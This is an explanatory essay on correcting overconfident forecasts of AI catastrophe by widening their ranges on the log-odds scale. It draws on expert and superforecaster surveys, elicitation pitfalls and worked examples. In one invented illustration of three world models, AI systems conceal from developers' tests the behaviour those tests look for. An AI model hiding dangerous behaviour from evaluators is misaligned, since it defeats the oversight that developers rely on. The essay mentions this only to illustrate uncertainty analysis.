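# Widening small probability estimates of AI catastrophe on the log-odds scale

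## What it means to widen a small probability estimate

Widening a probability estimate means broadening the range of uncertainty an assessor has put around it, because earlier assessors' ranges have often proved too narrow. Analysts can apply this correction to any uncertain quantity. For small probabilities of very large harms, a modest change in the range can decide whether a risk looks acceptable.

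Many estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or harm on a similar scale caused by artificial intelligence, fall in this group. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a group of people concerned about AI put it at 0.25. In another study, the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record of past predictions) gave 0.0038 for extinction through AI by 2100. Nobody can check these figures against a history of AI catastrophes, and the methods behind them are new. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art in modelling AI risk. They add that experts dispute both the structure of catastrophic risk scenarios and the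 values of the main parameters, and that most analyses convey this uncertainty through narrative instead of explicit probabilities.

Suppose an assessor puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a thousand, give or take a factor of ten, and a regulator will accept a probability of at most 1%. The assessor's range ends just below 1%, so the regulator could approve the system. But in fields where the outcomes were later known, assessors' ranges have repeatedly missed the truth more often than they should have. If this assessor is like those earlier ones, the range should be wider, and some of it may lie above the limit. To work out how much wider, the regulator needs a number derived from past errors and a scale on which to apply it.

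### The terms

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101, and a probability of 50% to odds of 1 to 1. When a probability is small, the odds are nearly equal to it.

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). They are zero at a probability of 50%, negative below it, and fall without limit as the probability approaches zero. Multiplying the odds by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Tripling the odds adds ln 3, or 1.10, and multiplying them by ten adds ln 10, or 2.30. Howes, in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, discusses the scale for extinction probabilities and notes that it stretches out the values near zero and one. Log-odds of −5 correspond to a probability of about 0.7%, so all smaller probabilities are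 spread over the half-line below −5. The probability corresponding to log-odds x is 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The stated range is the interval that an assessor gives around an estimate. Unless a source says otherwise, it is a 90% interval here, meaning that the assessor allows a 5% chance that the true value lies below it and a 5% chance that it lies above. The central estimate is the median of the assessor's uncertainty, so the assessor considers the true value equally likely to be above or below it. If an assessor gives a range of "a factor of ten" either way, the odds factor, r, is 10. The odds at the upper end are the central odds multiplied by r, and the odds at the lower end are the central odds divided by r. In log-odds, the range therefore extends ln r to either side of the central estimate, and this distance is its half-width.

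An assessor is overconfident, in the sense used here, when the stated ranges miss the true value more often than the stated confidence allows, as when 90% ranges miss four times in ten. This does not imply that the central estimates are too high or too low. The Irish Times (2024) reported an example from economic forecasting, a study of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968 for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey. The forecasters were experienced and regularly learned how their forecasts had turned out, but they had 53% confidence in their accuracy and were right 23% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were right in only two cases out of three.

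The pattern varies with how far ahead the forecasters look, however. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, splits forecasts from the same survey by horizon. At one to two years, squared errors were two to four times the variance the forecasters had stated, so their ranges were too narrow by a factor of about 1.4 to 2 (the square roots of those ratios). At less than a year, the forecasters tended to overstate their uncertainty. The margins of error are large, and for price inflation the data do not rule out perfect calibration at any horizon. Estimates of AI catastrophe usually extend decades ahead, and the people who make them get no feedback. That gives some reason to expect these estimates to resemble the longer-horizon forecasts, although forecasts of growth and prices are a distant comparison.

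The inflation factor, k, multiplies the half-width of a stated range to correct for overconfidence. If a forecaster expects economic growth of 2%, give or take 1 percentage point, an inflation factor of 2 widens the range to give or take 2 points and leaves the central estimate at 2%.

The tolerance limit, L, is the highest probability of a defined harm, over a defined period, that a decision-maker will accept. The regulator in the example above had a limit of 1%. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites these rules as a model.

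### Why a probability can have a range

Putting a range around a probability can seem like a mistake, because a probability already expresses uncertainty. A one-off catastrophe either happens or does not, so there seems to be no "true" 0.1% for the range to contain.

Lohn's brief illustrates what the range can describe with a six-sided die. Someone about to roll the die has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star is 1/6 if none of the unseen faces has a star, 2/6 if one does, 3/6 if two do and 4/6 if all three do. Each of these possibilities is a model of the die with its own probability of a star. The range from 17% to 67% describes ignorance about which model is correct. Seeing another face would narrow the range. If that face had no star, for example, the top of the range would fall to 3/6. The roll would still be random after the person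 had seen all six faces.

An assessor of AI risk is in a similar position, with models of the world in place of models of a die. In an invented example, the assessor considers three models. In the first, developers reliably find dangerous behaviour before release, and the probability of catastrophe over the period is 0.3%. In the second, their tests work unevenly, and the probability is 1%. In the third, AI systems can conceal what the tests look for, and the probability is 3%. An assessor who gives these models weights of 25%, 50% and 25% can reasonably state a central estimate of 1% with a range from 0.3% to 3%. Evidence about how well the tests work would shift the weights and so narrow the range.

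The objection is partly right. If the assessor had to place a single bet on the catastrophe, the weighted average of the three probabilities, about 1.3%, would be enough. The range is useful when more evidence may arrive before the decision, or when a decision-maker wants to know how likely the probability is to exceed a limit.

Published work on risk also separates the two layers, though what the outer layer represents varies. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. In their example that probability is one in a billion, but the reader assigns the same catastrophe a probability of one in a thousand if the argument is flawed, which is six orders of magnitude higher. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk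 project, includes a distribution over the probability of catastrophe because experts differ so widely and are poorly calibrated. This distribution represents disagreement between experts, which can be much wider or narrower than any one expert's uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues, who mostly test their method on AI-enabled cyberattacks, ask each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the interval contains the true value. They specify that the intervals reflect the expert's lack of knowledge and exclude natural variation from one case to the next. An inflation factor can sensibly widen this kind of range.

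The philosopher Toby Ord gave ranges of this sort for existential risks in his book *The Precipice*. His table lists a risk of about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI over the next hundred years, and he wrote that each estimate in it "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found this surprisingly precise for the subject and thought that uncertainty of whole orders of magnitude might remain appropriate even after years of research. A commenter on the post took the range to describe how far new information could move Ord's own estimate. That reading fits the account in terms of models, since Ord would learn which model holds from new information.

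The same commenter raised a harder problem, which is that the events in Ord's table are too few, too unlikely and too far off for anyone to test his calibration on them. One can only test an assessor on other events and hope that the result carries over. Inflation factors have the same limitation because they come from quantities whose true values people later learned. An analyst who applies one to AI catastrophe assumes that assessors misjudge their ignorance there about as badly as elsewhere. That assumption is open to dispute, but leaving a range unchanged amounts to applying a factor of 1, which also needs a defence.

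Lohn draws a more radical conclusion from the die. Because ignorance dominates the uncertainty about AI, he considers a single probability a poor way to express it. He recommends reporting the strength of the evidence for an outcome (Belief, 1/6 for the star) separately from what the evidence against it leaves open (Plausibility, 4/6). He points out that a figure of 0.25 is compatible with an expert who is 0.25 certain of catastrophe and 0.75 certain of the opposite, or with one who is 0.001 certain of catastrophe, 0.003 certain of the opposite and ignorant about the rest. This is a strong argument against a bare number. A range partly answers it, because the second expert would presumably state a far wider range than the first. A range also keeps the result in the same unit as the tolerance limit.

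### Two estimates to work with

Two invented estimates show how the correction works. Estimate A has a central value of 1% and an odds factor of 3. Ord also gave a factor of 3, but he applied it to the probability rather than the odds. Estimate B is the assessor's statement from the beginning, with a central value of 0.1% and an odds factor of 10. Its central value matches the sceptics' figure in Lohn's brief.

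For estimate A, the central odds are 0.01/0.99, or 1/99, and the log-odds are −ln 99 = −4.60. Tripling the odds gives 3/99, or 1/33, which is a probability of 1/34, or 2.9%. Dividing them by 3 gives 1/297, which is a probability of 1/298, or 0.34%. In log-odds, the range extends ln 3 = 1.10 on either side of the centre, from −5.69 to −3.50.

For estimate B, the central odds are 0.001/0.999, or 1/999, and the log-odds are −ln 999 = −6.91. Ten times these odds is 10/999, or a probability of 0.99%, and a tenth of them is 1/9,990, or a probability of 0.01%. The half-width is ln 10 = 2.30, so the log-odds range from −9.21 to −4.60.

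| | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Central odds | 1 to 99 | 1 to 999 |
| Central log-odds | −4.60 | −6.91 |
| Odds factor (r) | 3 | 10 |
| Half-width in log-odds (ln r) | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| Stated range in log-odds | −5.69 to −3.50 | −9.21 to −4.60 |
| Stated range in probability | 0.34% to 2.9% | 0.01% to 0.99% |

Both ranges are symmetric in log-odds and lopsided in probability. Estimate A extends 1.9 percentage points above its centre and only 0.7 below.

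### From the stated range to a decision

Alexander Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, recommended that analysts multiply a reported range by a default safety factor taken from past errors, an idea that he and his colleagues had been developing since 1992. In a book chapter of the same year, *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, he proposed this treatment for events of low probability and high consequence, such as an extreme rise in sea level. No publication appears to carry the whole computation through for AI catastrophe, so the worked figures for estimates A and B are original, and only their ingredients come from the literature. The work proceeds in this order:

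1. Establish what the estimate says, including the harm, the period and the meaning of the range.
2. Choose the scale on which to widen it.
3. Choose the inflation factor from a record of past errors.
4. Compute the widened range, and with it the expected probability, which is the average over the whole widened distribution.
5. Check the result against other corrections for overconfidence.
6. Compare the widened range with the tolerance limit, and decide what to do if the range lies on both sides of it.

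## Establishing what the estimate says before widening it

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, 169 forecasters, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts, took part in four stages between June and October. They first made private forecasts and then tried to persuade one another, with cash prizes for the most useful explanations. At the end, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, the figure already quoted from Lohn's brief, and the AI experts' median was 3%.

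Before applying an inflation factor to either figure, an analyst has to know which harm the estimate concerns, over which period, and on what conditions. The analyst also has to know whether the number is a median, a mean or a betting probability, and the confidence level of the range around it. The tournament's figures specify the harm and the period but come with no range for any individual forecaster, and other surveys leave out different details.

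### Harm, period and condition

The word "catastrophe" covers harms of very different sizes. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. For an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, the median was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

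Other surveys define catastrophe differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. The University of Queensland (2026) explains that "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A regulator who compared this 10% with a 1% limit for human extinction could reject a system over the risk of a purely financial loss.

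Even specialists can confuse one harm with another. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, gave the tournament's final AI figures as 0.38% and 3%. Elsewhere in the interview, he recalled them as 1% and 6%, which match the medians for extinction from any cause.

The period matters as much. The medians below come from the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel.

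| Group and harm | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2022): extinction through AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (2022): extinction through AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| LEAP experts (2026): AI kills over 10% of people, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts (2026): the same harm, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The superforecasters' figure for 2100 is 3,800 times their figure for 2030. Confusing the two would produce an error too large for any plausible inflation factor to correct. Estimate B, whose central value is 0.1%, can be misread in the same way. If the assessor meant 0.1% for the rest of the century but the analyst reads it as 0.1% a year, the analyst will calculate a risk of about 7% over 75 years, which is about seventy times too high.

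Changing both the harm and the period in a question can remove most of a disagreement. The sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% in Lohn's brief match a later FRI project, in which 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the arguments. Both figures run to 2100. The project also asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of harms, which included the human population falling by at least half together with a large drop in wellbeing. The sceptics then gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Karger took this to mean that the two groups disagree largely about timing. That is plausible, but the list of harms grew along with the period, so we cannot tell from these figures how much each change contributed.

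Many widely quoted estimates specify neither an outcome nor a time period. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from well-known people, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio (20%) and Roman Yampolskiy (99.9%). It warns that many experts give no period and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly. An analyst has to find out from whoever gave the estimate which outcome and period they meant, or else not widen it.

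Conditions are easier to overlook, because people often leave them out when they repeat a number. In LEAP's slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. FRI describes the difference in risk as roughly fivefold, which holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the medians differ by a factor of more than twelve. An assessor who accepts the panel's values for 2100, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress the other 80%, has an unconditional probability of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. Quoting the 10% without its condition would overstate that probability by a factor of nearly three.

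Some conditions concern the measures that a regulator is deciding on. In the survey of 272 experts, 18 risks were above 10% assuming current trends continue, but only 5 were assuming pragmatic mitigations over the next five years. A regulator deciding whether to require such mitigations needs both estimates. A regulator approving a system already subject to them needs only the estimate that takes them into account, because the other would overstate the danger.

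### The kind of number and the confidence level

The central estimate has to be a median, but a careful assessor asked for "the probability" of an event may well give a betting probability, which corresponds to the mean. The gap between the two grows as the range widens. If the uncertainty in estimate B is normally distributed in log-odds, its median of 0.1% corresponds to a mean of about 0.26%. If the assessor had instead given 0.1% as a betting probability, the median would be only about 0.04%, and an analyst who centred the range on 0.1% would start too high.

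A survey's median and mean summarise answers from many people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. Articles reporting 5% and 16% may therefore rest on the same data. Both figures are correct summaries of the group, but neither is the centre of any one researcher's uncertainty.

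An estimate may even measure something different from what a reader assumes. Panellists in an earlier LEAP survey estimated what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios for AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, then revised its report after readers pointed this out. The two quantities can differ greatly, since a forecaster can be sure that a scenario will not happen and still expect a fifth of the panel to choose it.

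*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%. The quoted range has no confidence level. He may have meant a 90% interval or a 50% interval, or he may have been declining to be more precise. Widening the range gives considerably different results depending on which reading is used.

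For a bell curve in log-odds, the 90% interval extends 2.44 times as far from the centre as the 50% interval. Suppose the assessor behind estimate B meant "a factor of ten" as a 50% interval. The 90% interval then has a half-width of 2.30 × 2.44 = 5.62, or an odds factor of about 275. Its upper end rises from 0.99% to about 22%, before any correction for overconfidence. Murray and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by asking each expert to state a confidence level with the interval.

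Published intervals can also describe sampling error, which has little to do with an assessor's ignorance. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* found the tournament's 95% confidence intervals for total extinction risk surprisingly narrow, with upper bounds only 2 to 5 times the lower ones. Another replied that these intervals concern what the median member of each group would forecast and leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty. With four times as many respondents, such an interval would be about half as wide, even if every respondent were as unsure as before. Multiplying it by an inflation factor would give a number with no useful meaning.

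### How the question affects the answer

The size of an estimate that passes all of these checks can still depend heavily on how the question was asked. Alongside the tournament, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI, between the superforecasters' figures and the experts'.

FRI then went back to people from the same sample with a different form of question. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, which ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) to a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction through AI fell to 1 in 30 million, and the median for extinction from all causes to 1 in 15 million. (One later analysis of the tournament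 attaches the 1 in 30 million to all causes, which is a mistake.)

For AI, the median fell by nearly six powers of ten. In log-odds it moved by 13.3, almost six times the half-width of estimate B. An inflation factor cannot correct this kind of error, because it widens the range without moving the centre.

FRI introduced the "1 in X" format and the list of rare events at the same time, so the experiment does not show what caused the fall. In a further test, FRI removed the rarest examples and several participants chose the lowest probability that remained, which suggests that the list was responsible. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people may be badly calibrated for rare events, or may only have wanted to say that the risk is very low. If they only wanted to say that, they would not defend either 2% or 1 in 30 million as their probability.

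The format itself may have an effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises communicators to use frequencies for probabilities below 1% and to keep the denominator constant. Readers who compare 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 sometimes think 1 in 700 is the larger risk. Pighin et al. (2023) discuss an experiment in which participants gave more money to a donation campaign that stated its figures as "1 in X" than to one that used another format. These findings concern people who read probabilities, but people who produce them may behave differently.

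As of September 2024, FRI had not repeated the test with superforecasters or domain experts, so it is unknown whether their estimates would fall as much. A smaller effect is plausible, because many of the experts had settled views on AI before the tournament and superforecasters have practice with probabilities. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports significant framing effects in expert surveys on AI, and even a much smaller effect would matter. A thousandfold fall, half the public's on the log scale, would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% into about 1 in 260,000.

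In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, FRI listed better methods of eliciting low probabilities among its five priorities. Karger later described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that asks people about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee or wasp stings, and varies the form of the question to see which form brings answers closest to the truth. With a few hundred participants, some forms had done better than others, but Karger did not yet know whether the result would hold. The experiment does not seem to have produced published results so far.

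Until it does, an analyst can at least ask the assessor for the same estimate in two formats, such as a percentage and a number of cases in 100,000. If the answers disagree, the assessor should reconcile them before anyone computes a range. Where nobody can go back to the assessor, Karger suggested that people who use such forecasts in models add some uncertainty to allow for the elicitation method, but he did not say how much.

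### Estimates that come without a range

Most of the figures above, including the tournament's medians and the 2026 panel's forecasts of AI catastrophe, are single numbers without ranges, so an inflation factor has no width to multiply. Treating such a number as exact means setting the odds factor to 1. Since ln 1 is zero, the widened range then has a half-width of zero whatever the inflation factor. Some tournament participants gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, which cannot be the centre of any range because its log-odds are minus infinity.

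The best remedy is to ask the assessor for a range afterwards. The range then describes one person's uncertainty about one quantity, and researchers have measured overconfidence in such ranges. The questions can follow those of Murray and colleagues. The assessor may stay close to the number already given, but asking for the two ends first and returning to the central estimate last may help. This only works if the assessor can be reached, which rules it out for most published figures.

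Analysts who cannot ask what an assessor meant often turn to the spread between assessors. In a later analysis of the tournament's raw data, the highest probability of extinction through AI by 2100 among 88 superforecasters was 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of zero. The 29 AI experts were closer together, with all but two giving answers between about one in a thousand and near certainty. But their answers for extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

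The spread between people's estimates does not measure any one person's uncertainty. Ten people who have seen the same three faces of Lohn's die might all give the same probability of rolling a star, though none of them knows what is on the other three faces. Something similar can happen with AI, because assessors read the same work. Karger recalled tournament experts who said they based their forecasts on Toby Ord's book. When several people borrow one estimate, their agreement adds little evidence.

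The opposite also happens, when people are each fairly sure but disagree with one another. In FRI's project, the sceptics and the concerned group were about 25 percentage points apart, and the best short-term question they examined would have closed only about one point of that gap on average. Averaging their views into one wide distribution would describe the group but might not match any member's view.

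The spread also depends on who takes part, and different participants would have produced a different spread even with the same evidence about AI. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

Multiplying the spread of central estimates by an inflation factor would also count some of the error twice. When people state ranges that are too narrow, their central estimates differ from one another by more than those ranges would suggest, so the spread already includes part of the error that the factor corrects.

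The spread is more useful as a check on stated ranges. Suppose a sceptic gives 0.1% with an odds factor of 10, and a concerned expert gives 25% with an odds factor of 3. The sceptic's range ends at 0.99% and the expert's begins at 10%. If both are estimating the same quantity, at least one range must exclude the true value. Frequent gaps like this would be evidence that AI forecasters themselves are overconfident, although they would not show which forecasters are wrong.

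A simulation can also supply a range. The analyst breaks the catastrophe down into steps, gives each input a distribution, and has a computer draw values and calculate the result thousands of times. The width of the range depends on the inputs and how they are related. Suppose a model multiplies four quantities, each known to within a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, their half-widths on a log scale combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and the result is uncertain by a factor of 9. If the errors all run in the same direction, the factor is 81. The analyst has to judge which case is closer to the truth, and can't tell from the output whether that judgement is wrong.

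The source of the inputs determines where the inflation factor belongs. Input ranges supplied by experts are probably too narrow. In the model just described, widening all four inputs by some factor widens the output by the same factor, so the analyst can apply the correction at either stage, but only once. With an inflation factor of 2, the uncertainty of 9 should become 81. Correcting both the inputs and the output would raise it to 6,561. If the input distributions represent disagreement between experts, as in the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, the output has the same problems as that spread. And no simulation covers the possibility that its own structure is wrong, a flaw Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg warned about.

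For an old published figure, none of these substitutes may be available. The analyst can still assume an odds factor, provided readers can see that it is an assumption. A factor of 3 widens the superforecasters' 0.38% to a range of 0.13% to 1.1%, and a factor of 10 widens it to 0.04% to 3.7%. The tournament's median gives no reason to prefer either range, so the analyst should carry both through the rest of the calculation.

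## Choosing the scale on which to widen

An inflation factor of 2 doubles the distance from the central estimate to each end of the stated range. The widened range depends on the units in which the analyst measures that distance, and percentage points work badly for small probabilities.

### Widening in percentage points

Doubling both distances in percentage points widens the stated range of estimate A to −0.33% to 4.9%, and that of estimate B to −0.08% to 1.9%. Both lower ends are impossible because a probability cannot be negative. Even a smaller correction can produce a negative lower end, since this happens at any inflation factor above about 1.5 for estimate A and above 1.11 for estimate B.

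The analyst can cut the range off at zero, but this shifts the centre. Suppose the uncertainty on each side of the central estimate follows half a bell curve, as Shlyakhter assumed for lopsided forecasts. Doubling the width then puts 18% of estimate B's probability below zero. Shlyakhter notes in his book chapter that where a limit is sharp, an analyst can easily remove the part of the distribution beyond it and scale up the rest to total 100%. For estimate B, this moves the median from 0.1% to about 0.35%, although the correction should have changed only the width.

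The upper end matters more to a regulator. The assessor behind estimate B allowed for a value ten times the central one. Doubling that uncertainty in percentage points raises the upper end to only 19 times the central value. Doubling it in log-odds raises the upper end to 100 times the central odds, which is a probability of 9.1%. Reaching 9.1% in percentage points would take an inflation factor of about ten.

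### Protocols that rescale linearly

Some protocols for questioning experts do rescale intervals in this way, but to make intervals with different confidence levels comparable, not to correct for overconfidence. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had 76 participants predict 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. The participants gave the same four answers that Murray and colleagues ask for, and the researchers converted every interval to 80% confidence. They multiplied the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80 and divided it by the participant's stated confidence, so an interval held with 50% confidence became 1.6 times as wide. They cut off any part of an interval that covered impossible values, such as those below zero.

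Hemming and colleagues chose this method because it is simple. They used the converted intervals mainly to let participants compare answers before revising them, and in their experience fitting a curve such as the log-normal made little difference to the graphs or the discussion. Their reasoning is sensible for that purpose. *Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia* applies the same formula to quantities such as the number of boats arriving and the number of dogs on each.

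Lee, Black and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing uncertainty in sighting records*, stretched intervals around actual probabilities. Five experts estimated the probability that each of 32 reported sightings of the Barbary lion, an extinct North African lion, was genuine. The team then extended all bounds to represent 100% confidence. In their example, a range from 0.5 to 0.9 that an expert gives with 80% confidence becomes 0.4 to 1, slightly wider than the formula used by Hemming and colleagues would give.

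This does little harm in the middle of the probability scale. But for estimate B, moving from 90% to 100% confidence with that formula uses a factor of 1.11 and gives a range from almost exactly zero to 1.1%. The assessor allowed a 5% chance that the true value exceeds 0.99%, but would now appear certain that it does not exceed 1.1%.

Another approach avoids impossible values by using beta distributions, which are confined to values between 0 and 1. In *Quantifying the impact of uncertainty on threat management for biodiversity*, researchers fitted them to bounds that 66 experts gave on quantities such as the probability that threatened species would persist for 100 years. An analyst who wants to correct for overconfidence still has to decide how to widen such a distribution. When the probability is small, raising the variance while holding the mean fixed concentrates more of the distribution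 near zero, which lowers the median.

### Three ways to multiply

An assessor who says "a factor of ten" is already thinking in terms of multiplication. Doubling the half-width on a logarithmic scale squares the factor, and in general, multiplying the half-width by k turns an odds factor of r into r^k. The analyst must still decide whether to multiply the probability, the odds or the hazard rate.

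The hazard rate, μ, is the rate at which the event would occur. If it is constant, the probability of the event within a time t is 1 − e^(−μt). *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* uses this formula for human survival. If the event has probability p over a whole period, the total hazard for that period, μt, is −ln(1−p). A probability of 0.1% corresponds to a total hazard of 0.0010005, and 50% to 0.69.

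The table below gives the upper end of estimate B on each scale. Depending on the column, "a factor of ten" means a factor on the probability, the hazard or the odds.

| Inflation factor | Combined factor | Percentage points | Log probability | Log-hazard | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.99% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.99% |
| 2 | 100 | 1.9% | 10% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 2.5 | 316 | 2.3% | 32% | 27% | 24% |
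| 3 | 1,000 | 2.8% | 100% | 63% | 50% |

The three logarithmic scales give almost the same answer for probabilities up to about 10% and diverge above that. Howes shows that log probability and log-odds agree for small values because the log-odds equal ln p − ln(1−p), and the second term is close to zero when p is small. Leaving it out changes the result by 0.01 at a probability of 1%, by 0.11 at 10% and by 0.69 at 50%.

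Log probability is unsuitable for large corrections, because any inflation factor above 3 would push the upper end of estimate B past 100%. Log-odds and log-hazard both keep it between 0% and 100%. Log-odds also have the advantage of treating an event and its absence alike, so widening a 99.9% probability of no catastrophe gives the same answer as widening a 0.1% probability of catastrophe. On the log-hazard scale, starting from the 99.9% gives an upper end of only 4.6% for catastrophe, about half the figure in the table.

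### Converting between periods

The log-hazard scale has an advantage when the estimate and the tolerance limit cover different periods. Suppose an assessor puts the risk at 0.1% a year with an odds factor of 10, the inflation factor is 2, and the regulator's limit applies to ten years.

An analyst who widens the annual estimate first multiplies its odds of 1 to 999 by 100, which gives odds of 100 to 999, or a probability of 9.1% a year. The chance of getting through ten such years without a catastrophe is 0.909^10, or about 39%, so the upper end for the decade is about 61%. An analyst who converts to ten years first gets a central estimate of 1 − 0.999^10, or 0.996%, and multiplying its odds by 100 gives an upper end of about 50%.

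| Scale | Widen, then convert to ten years | Convert to ten years, then widen |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 65% | 99.6% |
| Log-odds | 61% | 50% |
| Log-hazard | 63% | 63% |

If the rate is constant, widening an annual estimate on the log-hazard scale and then converting it to ten years gives the same result as converting it first. The ten-year hazard is ten times the annual hazard, so we can multiply by 10 to convert and by 100 to widen in either order. This does not hold on the log-odds scale, because odds do not add up over time in the same way.

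The discrepancy is negligible while all the probabilities are small. Before any inflation, the two orders give upper ends of 9.5% and 9.1% in log-odds for the same ten years. The discrepancy becomes noticeable once the upper end for the longer period passes about 10%. An analyst can then either work in log-hazard throughout or widen the figure for the period the assessor had in mind and convert afterwards, since the stated range describes the assessor's uncertainty about that figure.

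Both orders also assume that an error in the annual rate persists from year to year. That fits an assessor who doesn't know which model of the world is correct, because whichever model is correct would apply every year. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out and the range for the decade would be narrower.

A constant rate is a larger assumption. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* justifies it with survival records for a wide variety of species, but forecasters do not expect the risk from AI to be constant. Spreading the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 evenly over the years would put about 0.04% before 2030, about 400 times the 0.0001% they gave for that period. When possible, the analyst should ask the assessor for an estimate for the same period as the limit.

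### Reasons for a multiplicative scale

In a 1994 paper, Shlyakhter used logarithms for a quantity that closely resembles a small probability of catastrophe. His example estimate was of the extra lifetime risk of cancer for children who swallow soil containing benzene. The calculation multiplies the concentration of benzene, the amount of soil swallowed, the potency of benzene as a carcinogen and the exposure time, then divides by body weight. He used a bell curve for the logarithm of each of the first three quantities and measured errors as differences between logarithms.

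His inputs imply a median risk of about 0.16 in a billion, with a 5% chance that the risk exceeds about 1.4 in a billion. Allowing for errors like those in past physical measurements raised that upper value about sixfold, to about 9 in a billion. This almost doubled its distance from the median on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the distance on the ordinary probability scale would have raised the upper value only to 2.6 in a billion.

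In his book chapter, Shlyakhter did the same with relative risks, which compare the risk of a disease in exposed and unexposed people. One study of electricians at a naval shipyard found a relative risk of leukaemia of 3.0, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 7.0. A relative risk can take any value from zero to infinity, and 1 means no effect. He took logarithms to make the scale symmetric around 1.

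Doubling the width of the electricians' interval in logarithms gives a range from 0.56 to 16, which includes 1, so the study by itself would no longer be convincing evidence of harm. Doubling it on the ordinary scale gives a range from −0.4 to 11, which also includes 1, but the negative lower end is meaningless.

For sea level, Shlyakhter widened the uncertainty on the ordinary scale, in centimetres. He started from a projected rise of 33 centimetres by 2050, give or take 32, and noted that the widened range allowed for a fall in sea level, which is physically possible. His examples suggest widening by addition when a quantity can be negative and by multiplication when it cannot fall below zero.

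The structure of many catastrophes is also a reason to widen estimates by multiplying. Howes discusses a model in which a disaster causes extinction only if it starts, grows to a large scale, and then reaches everyone. The probability of extinction is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, so errors in them multiply, which means they add on a log scale.

Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) make a statistical argument for log-odds in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. They point out that errors in estimated probabilities cannot be symmetric on a scale with a limit at each end. An estimate of 0.1% can be too high by at most 0.1 percentage points but too low by as much as 99.9 percentage points. Log-odds remove both limits and let analysts use familiar curves such as the normal distribution. Their paper is about combining experts' estimates,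 but the point about errors applies equally to widening a single one.

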